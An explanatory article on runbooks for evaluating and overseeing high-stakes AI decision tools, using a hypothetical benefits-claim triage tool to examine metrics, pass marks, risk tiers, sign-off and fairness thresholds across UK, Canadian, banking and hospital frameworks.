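# Deployment evaluation runbooks for high-stakes AI decision tools: structure, pass-fail thresholds and escalation paths

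## What a deployment evaluation runbook is

A deployment evaluation runbook is the written procedure an organisation uses to decide whether an AI tool may be used for high-stakes decisions, and whether it may stay in use. It lists the tests staff run before launch, the results needed to pass, the people who sign off, and the steps to follow when the live tool goes wrong. A gate is a point where the tool cannot move forward until someone has judged the evidence.

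A decision tool is an AI system whose output determines, or is a main basis for, a decision about a person. Examples include a system that rejects loan applications by itself and one that gives a doctor a risk score to weigh alongside an examination. The stakes are high when a mistake can damage someone's health or deprive them of income, a job or liberty. The stakes depend more on the use than on the algorithm. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) gives the example of an algorithm that can pick out either cats or tumours, with very different risks in the two uses.

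Suppose that a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month and has enough officers to check about one in seven by hand. A tool gives every claim a score for the chance that something in it is wrong, and the claims with the highest scores go to an officer before payment. The tool itself refuses nobody. But a claimant whose correct claim lands in the queue waits longer for money, and a wrong claim that the tool misses gets paid. Social welfare systems are among those that the European Union's AI Act treats as high-risk, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?*

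"Runbook" is a term from software operations. Amazon Web Services (AWS)'s *OPS07-BP03 Use runbooks to perform procedures* defines it as "a documented process to achieve a specific outcome". At a minimum, a runbook lists the steps, the permissions they need, instructions for handling errors, an escalation contact and a named owner. AWS also advises having a colleague run the procedure before anyone relies on it.

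Few official documents about AI use the word "runbook", and those that do may mean something narrower. For example, *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), from the British government's digital office (CDDO), uses it only for live operation and incidents. The same content appears under other names. British departments have an "AI Testing Framework", which CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) describes as guidance for every phase from planning to live monitoring. Banks have model validation policies, and software firms have launch or readiness checklists. According to *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), pre-deployment practice in UK central government relies on assurance questionnaires, public transparency records and impact assessments. Someone looking for a department's runbook may therefore have to assemble it from several files.

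### Reporting standards, impact assessments and safety cases

Three other kinds of document overlap with a runbook, but an organisation can complete all three without deciding under what conditions it would refuse to launch the tool.

A reporting standard lists what the people who tested a tool must disclose. A well-known one, TRIPOD+AI, covers studies of medical prediction models. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a set of pre-launch tests for clinical tools, reviewed the standards for reporting trials and early live evaluations of medical AI and found that none gives a number a tool must reach before such a study is worth running. A study of the benefits tool could comply fully with a reporting standard even if it found that the tool misses half of all wrong claims.

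An impact assessment considers who could be harmed and how badly. The social impact assessment that Raji and colleagues describe identifies the social, economic and cultural harms a system could cause in its setting and judges their severity. At the benefits agency, someone would ask at this stage what a delayed payment does to a claimant with rent due. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, separate this forward-looking work from evaluation, which tests whether the feared failures occur, how often and under what conditions. They argue that the list of risks stays "declarative and symbolic" until the risks are tested, and that evaluators need the list to choose between tests.

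A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. It comes closest to a runbook because it ends in a judgement, but a runbook sets out a sequence of actions. In its safety case, the agency might argue that delays do little harm because officers clear the queue within five days. Its runbook would name who measures the queue and who switches the tool off if the delay reaches ten days.

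The link between a result and an action distinguishes a runbook, whatever its title. El Filali and Bedar centre their account of evaluation on this link, with results leading directly to decisions such as deployment, rollback or escalation.

### The measures

Most of the numbers in a runbook come from a table of four counts. The example here uses invented figures for a test of the benefits tool on a month's claims. To fill in the table, officers had to check all 10,000 claims by hand, including those the tool would have let through.

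| | Flagged for checking | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is wrong | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Claim is correct | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the condition the tool is meant to detect (500 of 10,000, or 5%). Sensitivity is the share of those cases that the tool flags (400 of 500, or 80%). Specificity is the share of the remaining cases that it correctly leaves unflagged (8,550 of 9,500, or 90%). Accuracy is the share of all cases that it classifies correctly (8,950 of 10,000, or 89.5%).

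Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and the easiest to misread. A tool that flagged no claims would be right about every correct claim, so it would reach 95% accuracy and outscore the real tool without finding any incorrect claims. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a review of 32 measures, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) class accuracy as "improper" for most medically relevant uses, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can be expected to score better on it than a model with the right ones.

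The probability that a flagged claim is wrong also depends on the base rate. In the table, 400 of the 1,350 flagged claims are wrong, about 30%. If only 1% of claims were wrong and the tool kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 80 wrong claims and 990 correct ones, so only about one flagged claim in thirteen would be wrong. A result from one region or type of benefit may therefore be misleading for another, even if the tool has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.

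Sensitivity and specificity describe the tool at one cut-off, while the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) describes how well it ranks claims across all cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible cut-off. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wrong claim ranks above every correct one. Calculating the AUROC requires the individual scores, not just the four counts.

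Calibration is how closely the tool's probabilities match what happens. If the tool gives a set of claims a 20% chance of being wrong, about 20% of them should turn out wrong. The crudest check divides the number of events observed by the number expected, which is the sum of all the probabilities. If the benefits tool's probabilities add up to 1,000 and officers find 500 wrong claims, the ratio is 0.5 and the tool overstates the overall risk twofold. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration, because probabilities that are too high for some claimants and too low for others can cancel out.

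A tool can rank cases well but be badly calibrated. In their review, Van Calster and colleagues show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It had an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 patients. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but surgeons following the new numbers would advise even the highest-risk patients against advanced surgery. For this reason, and because the AUROC ignores the consequences of each kind of error, Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUROC value can establish that a model is useful. Whether poor calibration matters to the benefits agency depends on how it uses the scores. If it always checks the top 1,350 claims, doubling every score doesn't change which claims it checks, but if it checks every claim above a 10% risk, doubling the scores gives it far more claims to check.

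### Pass mark and cut-off

That 10% is a cut-off, the score at which the tool flags, accepts or rejects a single case, and the tool applies it to claimants every day. A pass mark, such as "sensitivity of at least 85%", is the value a test result must reach for the whole tool to get through a gate when someone judges the evidence.

The literature uses "threshold" for both cut-offs and pass marks. The "decision threshold" in Van Calster and colleagues is a cut-off. When Raji and colleagues ask about the "threshold for acceptable performance", they mean a pass mark. Bellibatlu and colleagues use the word in both senses, and one of their tests sets a pass mark for how many patients may switch between flagged and unflagged when a hospital shifts the cut-off.

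Confusing them can let a tool pass without any improvement in the model. With the counts in the table, the benefits tool has a sensitivity of 80% and fails a pass mark of 85%. Suppose the team lowers the cut-off so that the tool catches 450 of the 500 wrong claims but also flags 1,900 correct ones. Sensitivity rises to 90% and the tool passes. The model and its AUROC are unchanged, but another 950 people with correct claims are waiting for a check, and the queue has grown to 2,350 files, well beyond what the officers can handle. A pass mark for sensitivity therefore means little unless the runbook also fixes the cut-off before the test or limits the number of false flags. Van Calster and colleagues make a related objection to requirements such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because meeting them can require very different cut-offs depending on the base rate and the specificity, regardless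 of whether the extra interventions are worthwhile.

In their view, the cut-off should depend on how serious each kind of error is. A cut-off at probability *p* means accepting up to (1 − *p*)/*p* false alarms for each true case found. Guidance for ADNEX often recommends 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed values from 5% (nineteen to one) to 40% (three to two). Such a wide range for one model and one operation suggests that a runbook should list the choice of cut-off separately and require separate sign-off for it.

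### Origins

Banks used written rules to approve or reject models well before the current wave of AI. In the United States, the central text was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the OCC, the office that supervises national banks. The guidance attributed model risk to errors in a model and misuse of a sound one. Its main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. Validation was generally assigned to staff who had not built the model, would not use it and had no stake in the result. They were to examine the model's design, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with what later happened.

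The guidance already contained much of a modern runbook. A bank was not to use a model with serious deficiencies, except under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them, and it was to reject any model it could not fix. If there was too little data to validate a model before first use, the bank had to record this and add other controls. Staff were to track how often people overrode the model, because frequent overrides are often a sign that it needs rebuilding. The guidance let each bank set its own limits on acceptable error. Regulators have since replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2*.

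Software operations contributed the launch checklist and the habit of writing down emergency steps in advance. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, included questions about what happens when a machine dies or a whole cluster goes offline. Google's *Introduction* to its book on running large services reports that engineers with a written playbook restored a failed service roughly three times as fast as engineers who improvised. It also describes how operations teams added a check for every past outage, and developers responded by relabelling launches as "incremental updates" or splitting products so that fewer features came up for review. Developers could evade a runbook for the benefits tool in the same way if it covers "new systems" but not a retrained model or a lower cut-off. Rees (2020), in *Why I Hate Our Playbooks*, also complains of playbooks so detailed, for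 fear of missing anything, that they are hard to maintain and search.

In 2017 engineers at Google adapted the checklist to machine learning. *The ML Test Score*, by Breck, Cai and colleagues, sets out 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earned half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score was the lowest of the four area totals, so a team with full marks in three areas and one point in monitoring scored 1. *The ML Test Score* warns that a system at that level may have "serious holes in reliability". The engineers interviewed 36 teams at Google and found no test that more than 80% of them had in place. One speech team was sure that its system could not be biased because it handled only "vectors of numbers", but became less sure when the interviewers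 asked whether anyone had tried it on African American Vernacular English.

A team earns points for testing its tool, whether or not the tool passes. Breck and colleagues suggest pass marks for individual releases, such as an error rate below 5% on a given slice of the data, but only as examples. Bellibatlu and colleagues criticize the rubric for leaving out statistical fairness tests. They are right about formal statistics, but two of the 28 tests cover quality on important slices of the data and differences between groups of users.

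Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, added the question of harm to people outside the organisation. They proposed a five-stage internal audit, completed before launch. Auditors first review the intended use and its likely social effects. They then map who built what, interview those people and begin a list of possible failures, a method borrowed from aerospace and other safety engineering. Next they collect the documents that should exist, including the model card, which describes how a model was made and how it performs for different groups. In the fourth stage they run tests aimed at the failures ranked most serious. Finally, they compare the results with the organisation's declared principles, agree repairs with the engineers and file everything in a history modelled on those medical device makers must keep.

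Two imaginary client projects illustrate the process. A photo booth that takes a picture when people smile can go ahead after changes such as more varied training data and a consent screen. A tool that screens reports of child abuse may be stalled or cancelled, because an error can separate a family or leave a child in danger.

The weak point of internal audits is their lack of independence. Raji and colleagues conceded that internal auditors share an interest with the team they audit, and Verma and colleagues reported that outsiders do not see such audits as credible, partly because the results are seldom shared outside the organization. The bank guidance included measures to address this, tying validators' pay to the quality of their criticism and giving them authority to escalate findings. The audit framework went no further than the bank guidance on pass marks. Raji and colleagues asked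 how close to parity is close enough when auditors find that a tool works better for one group than for another. They noted that safety engineers usually set a maximum tolerable level of risk, but left the equivalent threshold for social harm undecided.

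## Stages, evidence and sign-off

The "reference operating model" on CDDO's website (version 1.0, May 2026) gives British departments a template for taking a tool from first idea to live service. A team first assigns its tool to a risk tier, then takes it through four phases, each with its own gate. At the end, a named official accepts responsibility for the launch. We can use the benefits tool to test how well this works.

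### Choosing the tier

The tiers run from R1 to R4. R1 (low) covers internal lookups and searches of non-personal content. R2 (medium) covers drafting assistants and non-binding guidance. R3 (high) covers eligibility and case prioritisation, and explicitly includes benefits triage. R4 (critical) covers decisions with legal or safety consequences, statutory functions and "vulnerable cohorts".

An assessor could defend either R3 or R4 for the benefits tool. It sorts claims for checking, which suggests R3, but many claimants are ill, disabled or short of money, and paying benefits is normally a statutory function, which suggests R4. At R3 the agency validates the tool formally, tests its results for subgroups, has security specialists attack it and gives claimants a defined route of appeal. At R4 the agency must also bring in outsiders to run a test campaign and audit the tool's fairness, and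 a minister has to see the case.

The service or product owner is accountable for the tier and consults lawyers and the data protection officer. The owner also runs the service, and a lower tier means less work and no external audit. A strategic board approves the policy on tiers, but no board has a role in classifying a particular tool in CDDO's table of roles.

The document also labels its risk tiers in two incompatible ways. The overview has "R1 Minimal → R4 Eager", while the tier descriptions run from Low to Critical. "Minimal" and "Eager" probably come from a scale of risk appetite, which is how much risk a department is willing to take, whereas a tier is how much harm a tool could do. CDDO's *Purpose of the Toolkit* has five levels of appetite (averse, minimal, cautious, open, eager), which follow the Orange Book, the government's guide to risk management. A department with an "eager"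 appetite on fairness would accept a high risk to people's rights in return for exceptional benefits, so anyone who read R4 in that sense would take the most risk with the most dangerous tools. R4 has the strictest controls in the document, so Low to Critical must be the intended scale.

### Four phases

The tier sets how deep the evidence must go, and the phases set the order in which the team collects it.

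| Phase | Question at the gate | Main evidence | Permitted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Is this a valid use of AI, and can the team identify the risks? | Reasons for using AI, prototype results, log of failure types, first risk register, comparison with rules or manual work | Proceed, pivot, stop |
| Managed beta | Can the service work safely with limited users under controlled conditions? | Results on representative scenarios, privacy assessment, threat model, model card, rollback plan, accessibility and fairness tests | Proceed, remediate, pause |
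| Beta | Can it work safely with real users? | Performance dashboard, tests of suppliers' components, log of a rehearsed rollback, incident runbook, plan for monitoring differences between groups | Proceed, remediate, pause |
| Live | Can it run safely at scale, even when the AI degrades, fails or changes? | On-call contacts, live dashboards, audit logs, controls on updates, fallback if the supplier fails | Go live, limited live, delay, reassess |

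For the benefits tool, the most useful part of the pilot is the comparison with simpler methods. If officers picked 1,350 claims at random, they could expect to find about 68 wrong ones, compared with the tool's 400. But if a plain rule, such as flagging claims with a recent change of income, found 380 in a queue of the same length, the agency would have to decide whether another 20 a month justify a model that it must monitor, explain and defend. During the pilot, assessors also ask the team what would make it stop.

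In the managed beta, the agency might give the scores to twenty officers in one office. The phrase "limited users" doesn't fit this tool well, because officers use it but its mistakes affect claimants. Twenty officers can process many claims, so limiting the number of officers protects claimants only if the agency also limits the number of claims the tool sorts. The team also has to rehearse a rollback during the beta, which here means switching the tool off and choosing claims for checking by the old method. The runbook should therefore describe that method, and someone should still know how to use it.

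CDDO lists "stop" as a permitted decision only in the pilot. At the later gates the agency can pause, delay or send the tool back for repairs, and a pause can become permanent, but no listed decision ends the project. An explicit power to cancel would be most useful in these later phases, when the best evidence of harm arrives and the agency has already spent its money and trained its staff. The internal audit that Raji and colleagues designed allowed for cancellation at the end.

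The phase names may also confuse teams, because government assessors who review digital services use a different sequence. CDDO's *Service Assessment Questions* contains 272 sample questions, 45 of them specific to AI, for alpha, beta, live and a technical call beforehand. A team in "managed beta" has to work out for itself which set applies.

### Commitments and the evidence pack

Across all tiers and departments, CDDO requires seven commitments before deployment:

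1. a recorded risk tier and a named senior responsible owner (SRO), the official who answers for the service
2. privacy and equality impact assessments, signed off before any real user touches the service
3. from R2 upwards, a public entry under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's format for disclosing its algorithmic tools
4. tested routes for overriding the tool, appealing, falling back to another method and switching the tool off
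5. live monitoring, with thresholds that the team defines before launch
6. evidence that the service works for people with different accents and dialects, disabilities or low digital confidence
7. one evidence pack and one log of the decisions at each gate

A tool that falls short on any of them counts as an experiment and has to stay in a controlled environment. Some of the detail fits chatbots better than scoring tools. For example, accents don't affect a model that reads claim forms, so the benefits agency would do better to check whether the model flags people more often when an interpreter helped them fill in the form.

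The commitments conflict with the same document's table of controls for each tier. In the table, an R1 tool needs a product owner instead of an SRO and a "legal screen" instead of the two impact assessments, while an R2 tool needs a privacy assessment but no equality assessment. A team with a low-tier tool can't tell which version to follow. At R3 the two lists agree on these points, but the benefits agency would face a smaller contradiction. The tier descriptions require quarterly re-certification only for R4, but the evidence for the live phase includes it for R3 as well.

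The evidence pack consists of eight templates, including a one-page account of the service, a model card, an incident report, the gate log and a tracker for the 14 points of the Service Standard, the government's criteria for digital services. For each point, the tracker lists a claim, where the evidence is, an owner and a red, amber or green rating. CDDO also supplies a four-point scale for the team's answers to assessors. Like Google's ML Test Score, the scale doesn't grade the tool itself. An answer of "We have tested this" scores 1. To score 4, the benefits team would have to report, say, that the tool flags correct claims from disabled people more often than correct claims from other people, describe the control it has added, name that control's owner and explain when the team will revise it.

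The test results come from a separate framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), which sets out nine modules of tests covering areas such as data, bias, robustness and user acceptance. Boban chairs the cross-government testing community and heads quality engineering at the Government Digital Service (GDS). The reviewers came from bodies including the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions and NHS England. The framework grew out of a workshop in March 2025, and a beta version followed in June, according to CDDO.

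In the framework Boban describes, the team writes down target values during planning, before there is a model to test. Testing of a major system ends with a formal report that makes one of three recommendations: proceed, proceed with conditions, or not ready. The team then runs an operational acceptance test to confirm that staff can override the tool, reverse its decisions and shut it down, and that the team can measure how long a shutdown takes. Approval leaves a record, such as meeting minutes or a signed form. Departments can adapt the framework, which Boban calls a common foundation and "not a fixed prescription".

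CDDO's *AI Assurance Questionnaire v4.3*, which consolidates the Home Office's approach, has 146 questions. Of these, 47 apply to every system, another 95 to high-risk systems and four to generative AI, so the benefits team would have to answer 142. Planning and design accounts for 87 of the 146, deployment for 11, and monitoring and maintenance for 11. CDDO says this concentration is expected for an upfront framework, which is fair, but it means a team can answer most of the questions before the tool has processed any claims. The questionnaire's three risk labels (all, high-risk and generative) also don't correspond to R1 to R4, so a team can't use them to tell an R3 tool from an R4 one.

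### Who signs

The model is inconsistent about who approves a launch. In the table of roles, the SRO is accountable for the go-live decision, the product owner does the work and the department's Assurance Board is only consulted. In the description of the boards, the Assurance Board "approves go-live" and makes the decision at each gate. A third passage supports the second version by requiring the board's sign-off for every R3 or R4 tool.

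Suppose the Assurance Board rejects the benefits tool because it misses most incorrect claims from self-employed people, but the SRO, who has a savings target, wants to launch anyway. Under the table of roles, the SRO may proceed after hearing the board's advice, whereas the other two passages rule out the launch. An agency that copies the model needs to add a sentence resolving this conflict, for instance that a launch requires both signatures and either party can refuse.

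A low-tier tool (R1 or R2) that matches a pattern on a pre-approved list can go live with the standard controls and no individual board review. CDDO's reason is that the most common failure in departments is "not deploying at all", because nobody knows what would be good enough. This is a good argument, since a board hearing for an assistant that summarises meetings would waste time.

The benefits tool can't use this route at R3, but the route gives the tool's owner another reason to prefer R2. The owner could describe the score as non-binding guidance for officers and look for an approved pattern that seems to fit. Developers at Google avoided launch reviews in a similar way. The obvious fix is to have someone outside the product team confirm every R1 and R2 classification, which would take minutes for most tools.

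### Standing of the UK model

The model is best read as a detailed draft, although it is worded like a rule. It describes its commitments as "mandatory" and allows departments to add to the four tiers but not redefine them. However, CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement*, the web page that lists the model among its resources, carries a notice that the page is an alpha version and "not an official GOV.UK page", for use only in developing content for later publication. The model cites no law or instruction that obliges departments to follow it. It names no issuing body, apart from crediting a quotation to "GCAIO / DSIT" (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology). Neither the model nor the web page names a department that uses the model.

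The institutions around it have since changed. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet from 22 July, the Prime Minister decided to redistribute DSIT's functions among other departments. GDS goes to the culture department and responsibility for public-sector AI adoption to the Cabinet Office. One of the model's five source documents, the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), was published on GOV.UK as guidance on 8 September. Under the toolkit, teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two scores. Departments set their own risk appetite, preferably with approval from the departmental board.

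### Canada's scored assessment

Canada's binding counterpart for federal departments is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The benefits tool would very likely fall within the directive because it helps decide whose payment is held for a check.

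A Canadian department begins with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, whereas a British product owner would begin by reading four descriptions. The questions cover the system's design, algorithm, type of decision, impact and data, and they carry different weights. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The answers produce a percentage score, which falls into one of four impact levels, from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). An appendix to the directive lists the duties for each level.

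Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, only a new assessment with updated information can lower an impact level. Carrying out the safeguards that the level requires doesn't lower it. Otherwise, a department at level 3 could promise the level 3 safeguards, claim that the risk had fallen to level 2 and then drop the safeguards that level 2 doesn't require.

Peer review requirements depend on a project's level. Projects at levels 2, 3 and 4 must have a peer review, and those at level 1 are exempt, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The requirements for reviewers also vary by level. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, places an imagined federal tool for sorting visa applications at level 3, which gives some indication of where the benefits tool might fall. Etemad works for a consultancy that offers its own compliance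 framework, so this is an informed reading, not an official classification.

The department must finish the assessment and publish the final results before the system goes into production. It must then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive*, a draft from November 2024, assigns responsibility to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme or another senior official whom the deputy head names. The amended directive now also applies to older systems. Etemad reports that those developed or procured before 24 June 2025 had to comply by 24 June 2026.

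The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so staff can understate an impact as easily as a British owner can pick a low tier. But a fixed calculation turns the Canadian answers into a level, and the results go on a public website, where a claimants' group could compare them with what its members experience. The public can learn from a British transparency entry that a tool exists, but the model does not require the reasoning behind the tool's tier to be published.

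### The hospital sequence

Hospitals that adopt a diagnostic or risk-scoring tool often order the stages by how much the tool can affect patients. Staff first test it on past records with known outcomes (retrospective validation). They then run it on current patients without showing its output to clinicians (a silent trial). The last stage before wider use is a supervised period, usually in one ward or clinic, when clinicians see the output but check it closely.

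Each stage provides evidence that the previous one can't. Past records may be tidier than live data, and a silent trial exposes that difference without putting patients at risk, because clinicians don't see the tool's scores. Testing how clinicians react to a score requires a later stage in which they see it.

The UK model has no silent phase. Its team moves from a prototype in the pilot to a limited group of users in the managed beta. The benefits agency could add a silent phase with little extra work. For a month, the tool would score every new claim while officers chose which to check in the usual way, and nobody would see the scores until the month was over. The agency would learn how the tool performs on real claims before any claimant waited longer because of it. Officers would also need to check a random sample of low-scoring claims to find out what the tool misses.

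### Overruling and independence

In the British, Canadian and hospital procedures, someone first classifies the possible harm (for many hospital tools, through the risk class of a medical device), then the team gathers evidence, and then an identifiable person or committee makes the decision. Classifying the harm first is sensible because a team that had already seen its results could choose a tier whose requirements those results met.

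The sources differ on what happens after a poor result. In the British documents, a senior person can often accept a failure if this is recorded. Boban requires teams to fix ethical and safety problems or have governance "explicitly" accept them, and allows a remaining disparity between groups if someone signs it off with reasons. CDDO is stricter about its numerical floors, which a department may relax only with the AI Governance Board's approval. In Canada, no score on the impact assessment counts as a fail. Even level 4 leads only to a list of duties, so rejecting a tool outright requires a separate decision by an official. Hospitals vary, but a clinical lead or committee usually decides under local rules whether a tool moves to the next stage.

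It is reasonable to let someone overrule a failed result. The benefits tool might miss a target by half a point while the method it replaces does far worse. The danger is an override that has no consequences for the person who grants it. A runbook can guard against that by requiring that person's name, their reasons and an expiry date, after which the tool must pass or be withdrawn.

Independence varies even more. The 2011 guidance for American banks called for validators with no stake in the model. The UK model requires independent assurance only at R4, and for an R3 tool, people from the same department can hold every role in the go-live decision. Canada requires peer review earlier, from level 2 of its four-level scale, but the department that wants the system also selects the reviewers. A hospital that runs its own silent trial is independent of the company selling the tool, but its managers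 may already have announced the purchase. For the benefits agency, the easiest improvement would be to have another department's analysts rerun the main tests. They would need the data and a week or two, and they wouldn't have to meet the agency's savings target.

### What four frameworks leave thin

*Beyond the Questionnaire* compares four general frameworks that British departments encounter: the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST (the American standards institute), the OECD's AI Principles, the EU's AI Act and the UK's AI Playbook. The preprint divides a system's life into four parts and grades each framework's coverage of each part as dense, partial, implicit or absent.

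| | NIST | OECD | EU AI Act | UK Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Dense | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Activation | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Implicit |
| Live operation | Partial | Partial | Dense | Dense |
| Shared learning | Implicit | Implicit | Partial | Partial |

At activation, when the tool goes live, the team should record its normal behaviour. For example, suppose the benefits tool flagged 13.5% of claims in the test and flags 19% six months after launch. If the team recorded 18.5% in the first live month, the flag rate has barely changed since launch, and the team should find out why the test was unrepresentative. If it recorded 13.5%, something has changed since launch. Without a record, the team can't tell which happened. The preprint also recommends that the team set alert thresholds at this stage and sign a handover to the staff who run the service.

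Shared learning means passing lessons from one organisation to others. None of the four frameworks sets up a working channel through which a department that finds a fault in its tool could warn another that is about to buy a similar one.

One person assigned the grades, and the line between "partial" and "implicit" is a fine one. The EU's "partial" for activation is inferred from the Act's requirement for a monitoring plan in the technical documentation, since such a plan arguably needs a baseline. The preprint's author runs a company that builds tools for activation and live monitoring, and so has a commercial interest in one of the two gaps. The other gap, in shared learning, doesn't match the company's products in the same way. The preprint includes the reasoning for all sixteen grades, so readers can check them against the frameworks. It offers no evidence that filling either gap reduces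 harm, but it proposes trials in several departments to find out.

The UK operating model, which was not one of the four, seems to fill both gaps only partly. CDDO has teams set the baseline for detecting drift during the pilot and their monitoring thresholds before launch, but includes no step for measuring normal behaviour again in the first weeks of live service. For shared learning, the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with GDS and a team at DSIT. This advice is voluntary and appeared nearly seven weeks after the Cabinet Office announced that DSIT's functions would move elsewhere.

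## Where pass marks come from

A British government department that follows CDDO's operating model must set its pass marks before launch, and the model sets minimums for four measures. Other organisations base their pass marks on a legal convention, talks with a regulator, the performance of the method the tool would replace, or how serious each kind of error is. The same tool can pass under one of these methods and fail under another.

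### Central floors

CDDO sets its floors by risk tier:

| Measure | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy, at least | 70% | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Subgroup gap in accuracy, at most | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Unsupported claims, at most | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Correct refusal of unsafe or out-of-scope requests, at least | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

A service below the floor must pause, a service in an "amber band" must fix the problem, and a service above a "green threshold" may operate. But the table has only one number for each measure and tier, so a department has to decide where amber ends and green begins. CDDO doesn't explain how it derived any of the numbers. The model doesn't link 92% to a study, to the harm an error does or to the record of an existing service.

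The last two measures are for systems that write text. The benefits tool only produces a score, so its team would look at accuracy and the subgroup gap. Its accuracy of 89.5% fails the R3 floor of 92%, but a tool that flagged nobody would be 95% accurate and pass even at R4.

This problem gets worse as the condition gets rarer. If 2% of claims were wrong, a tool that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate and clear the strictest floor by three percentage points. The benefits tool, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, would score 89.8% and fail at R3. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) begins with a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always returned "no melanoma" could score about as well.

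A tool can also meet an accuracy floor through a change that makes it miss more wrong claims. Suppose the benefits team raises the cut-off until the tool flags only 100 claims, of which 80 are wrong. Accuracy rises to 95.6% and the tool passes at R4, but it now misses 420 of the 500 wrong claims.

Accuracy depends on the mix of cases in the test. CDDO measures it on a "golden / held-out set", meaning cases with known answers that the developers did not use for training. It doesn't specify the mix, so two departments could test the same tool honestly and report different accuracies. If a team used equal numbers of wrong and correct claims, the tool that flags nobody would score 50%, and the benefits tool would score 85% and still fail. No mix could lift the benefits tool above 90%, because its accuracy is an average of its sensitivity (80%) and its specificity (90%), weighted by the mix.

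The floor for the subgroup gap has a related weakness. Suppose that 5% of claims are wrong in each of two groups and that the tool finds 80% of them in both, but flags 10% of correct claims in the first group and 15% in the second. Its accuracy is 89.5% for the first group and 84.75% for the second. The gap is under five points, so the tool passes at R3, even though people with correct claims in the second group have to wait for a check 50% more often than those in the first.

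The accuracy floors make more sense for an assistant that answers questions about opening hours or eligibility rules, where one kind of wrong answer is about as bad as another. For a tool that looks for something rare, a runbook needs at least two pass marks, one for missed cases and one for needless flags.

### The four-fifths rule

American employers have long compared groups by a ratio instead of a difference. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978, in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the codified text (EEOC, 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

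In San José State University's *"4/5 Rule" Example*, an employer selects 40 of 100 men (40%) and 30 of 50 women (60%). Four-fifths of the women's rate is 48%, so the men's rate falls short: it is only 0.67 times the women's rate.

A ratio below 0.8 does not by itself make the procedure unlawful. Under the guidelines, the employer must then show that the procedure is valid, for example with data showing that it predicts job performance. The employer should also look for an equally valid procedure with less impact. A runbook is therefore stricter than the guidelines if it fails every tool below 0.8, and more lenient if it treats reaching 0.8 as proof of fairness.

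The ratio is unreliable in small samples. If an employer hires four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. In large samples, a ratio above 0.8 can hide a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. An employer that accepts 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.83, although it accepts 1,000 fewer women than men. Under the guidelines, agencies may disregard a low ratio that rests on small numbers and lacks statistical significance, and they may act on a higher one if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The rule had been in use for more than 20 years when Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) gave reasons for caution about it in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*.

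People who borrow the rule for other decisions must also choose which outcome to count, because that choice changes the ratio. The tool flags 13.5% of all claims in the first group of claimants above and 18.25% in the second. If "selected" means paid without a check, the rates are 86.5% and 81.75%, and the ratio is 0.95, which passes easily. If the agency compares the flag rates, the ratio is 0.74.

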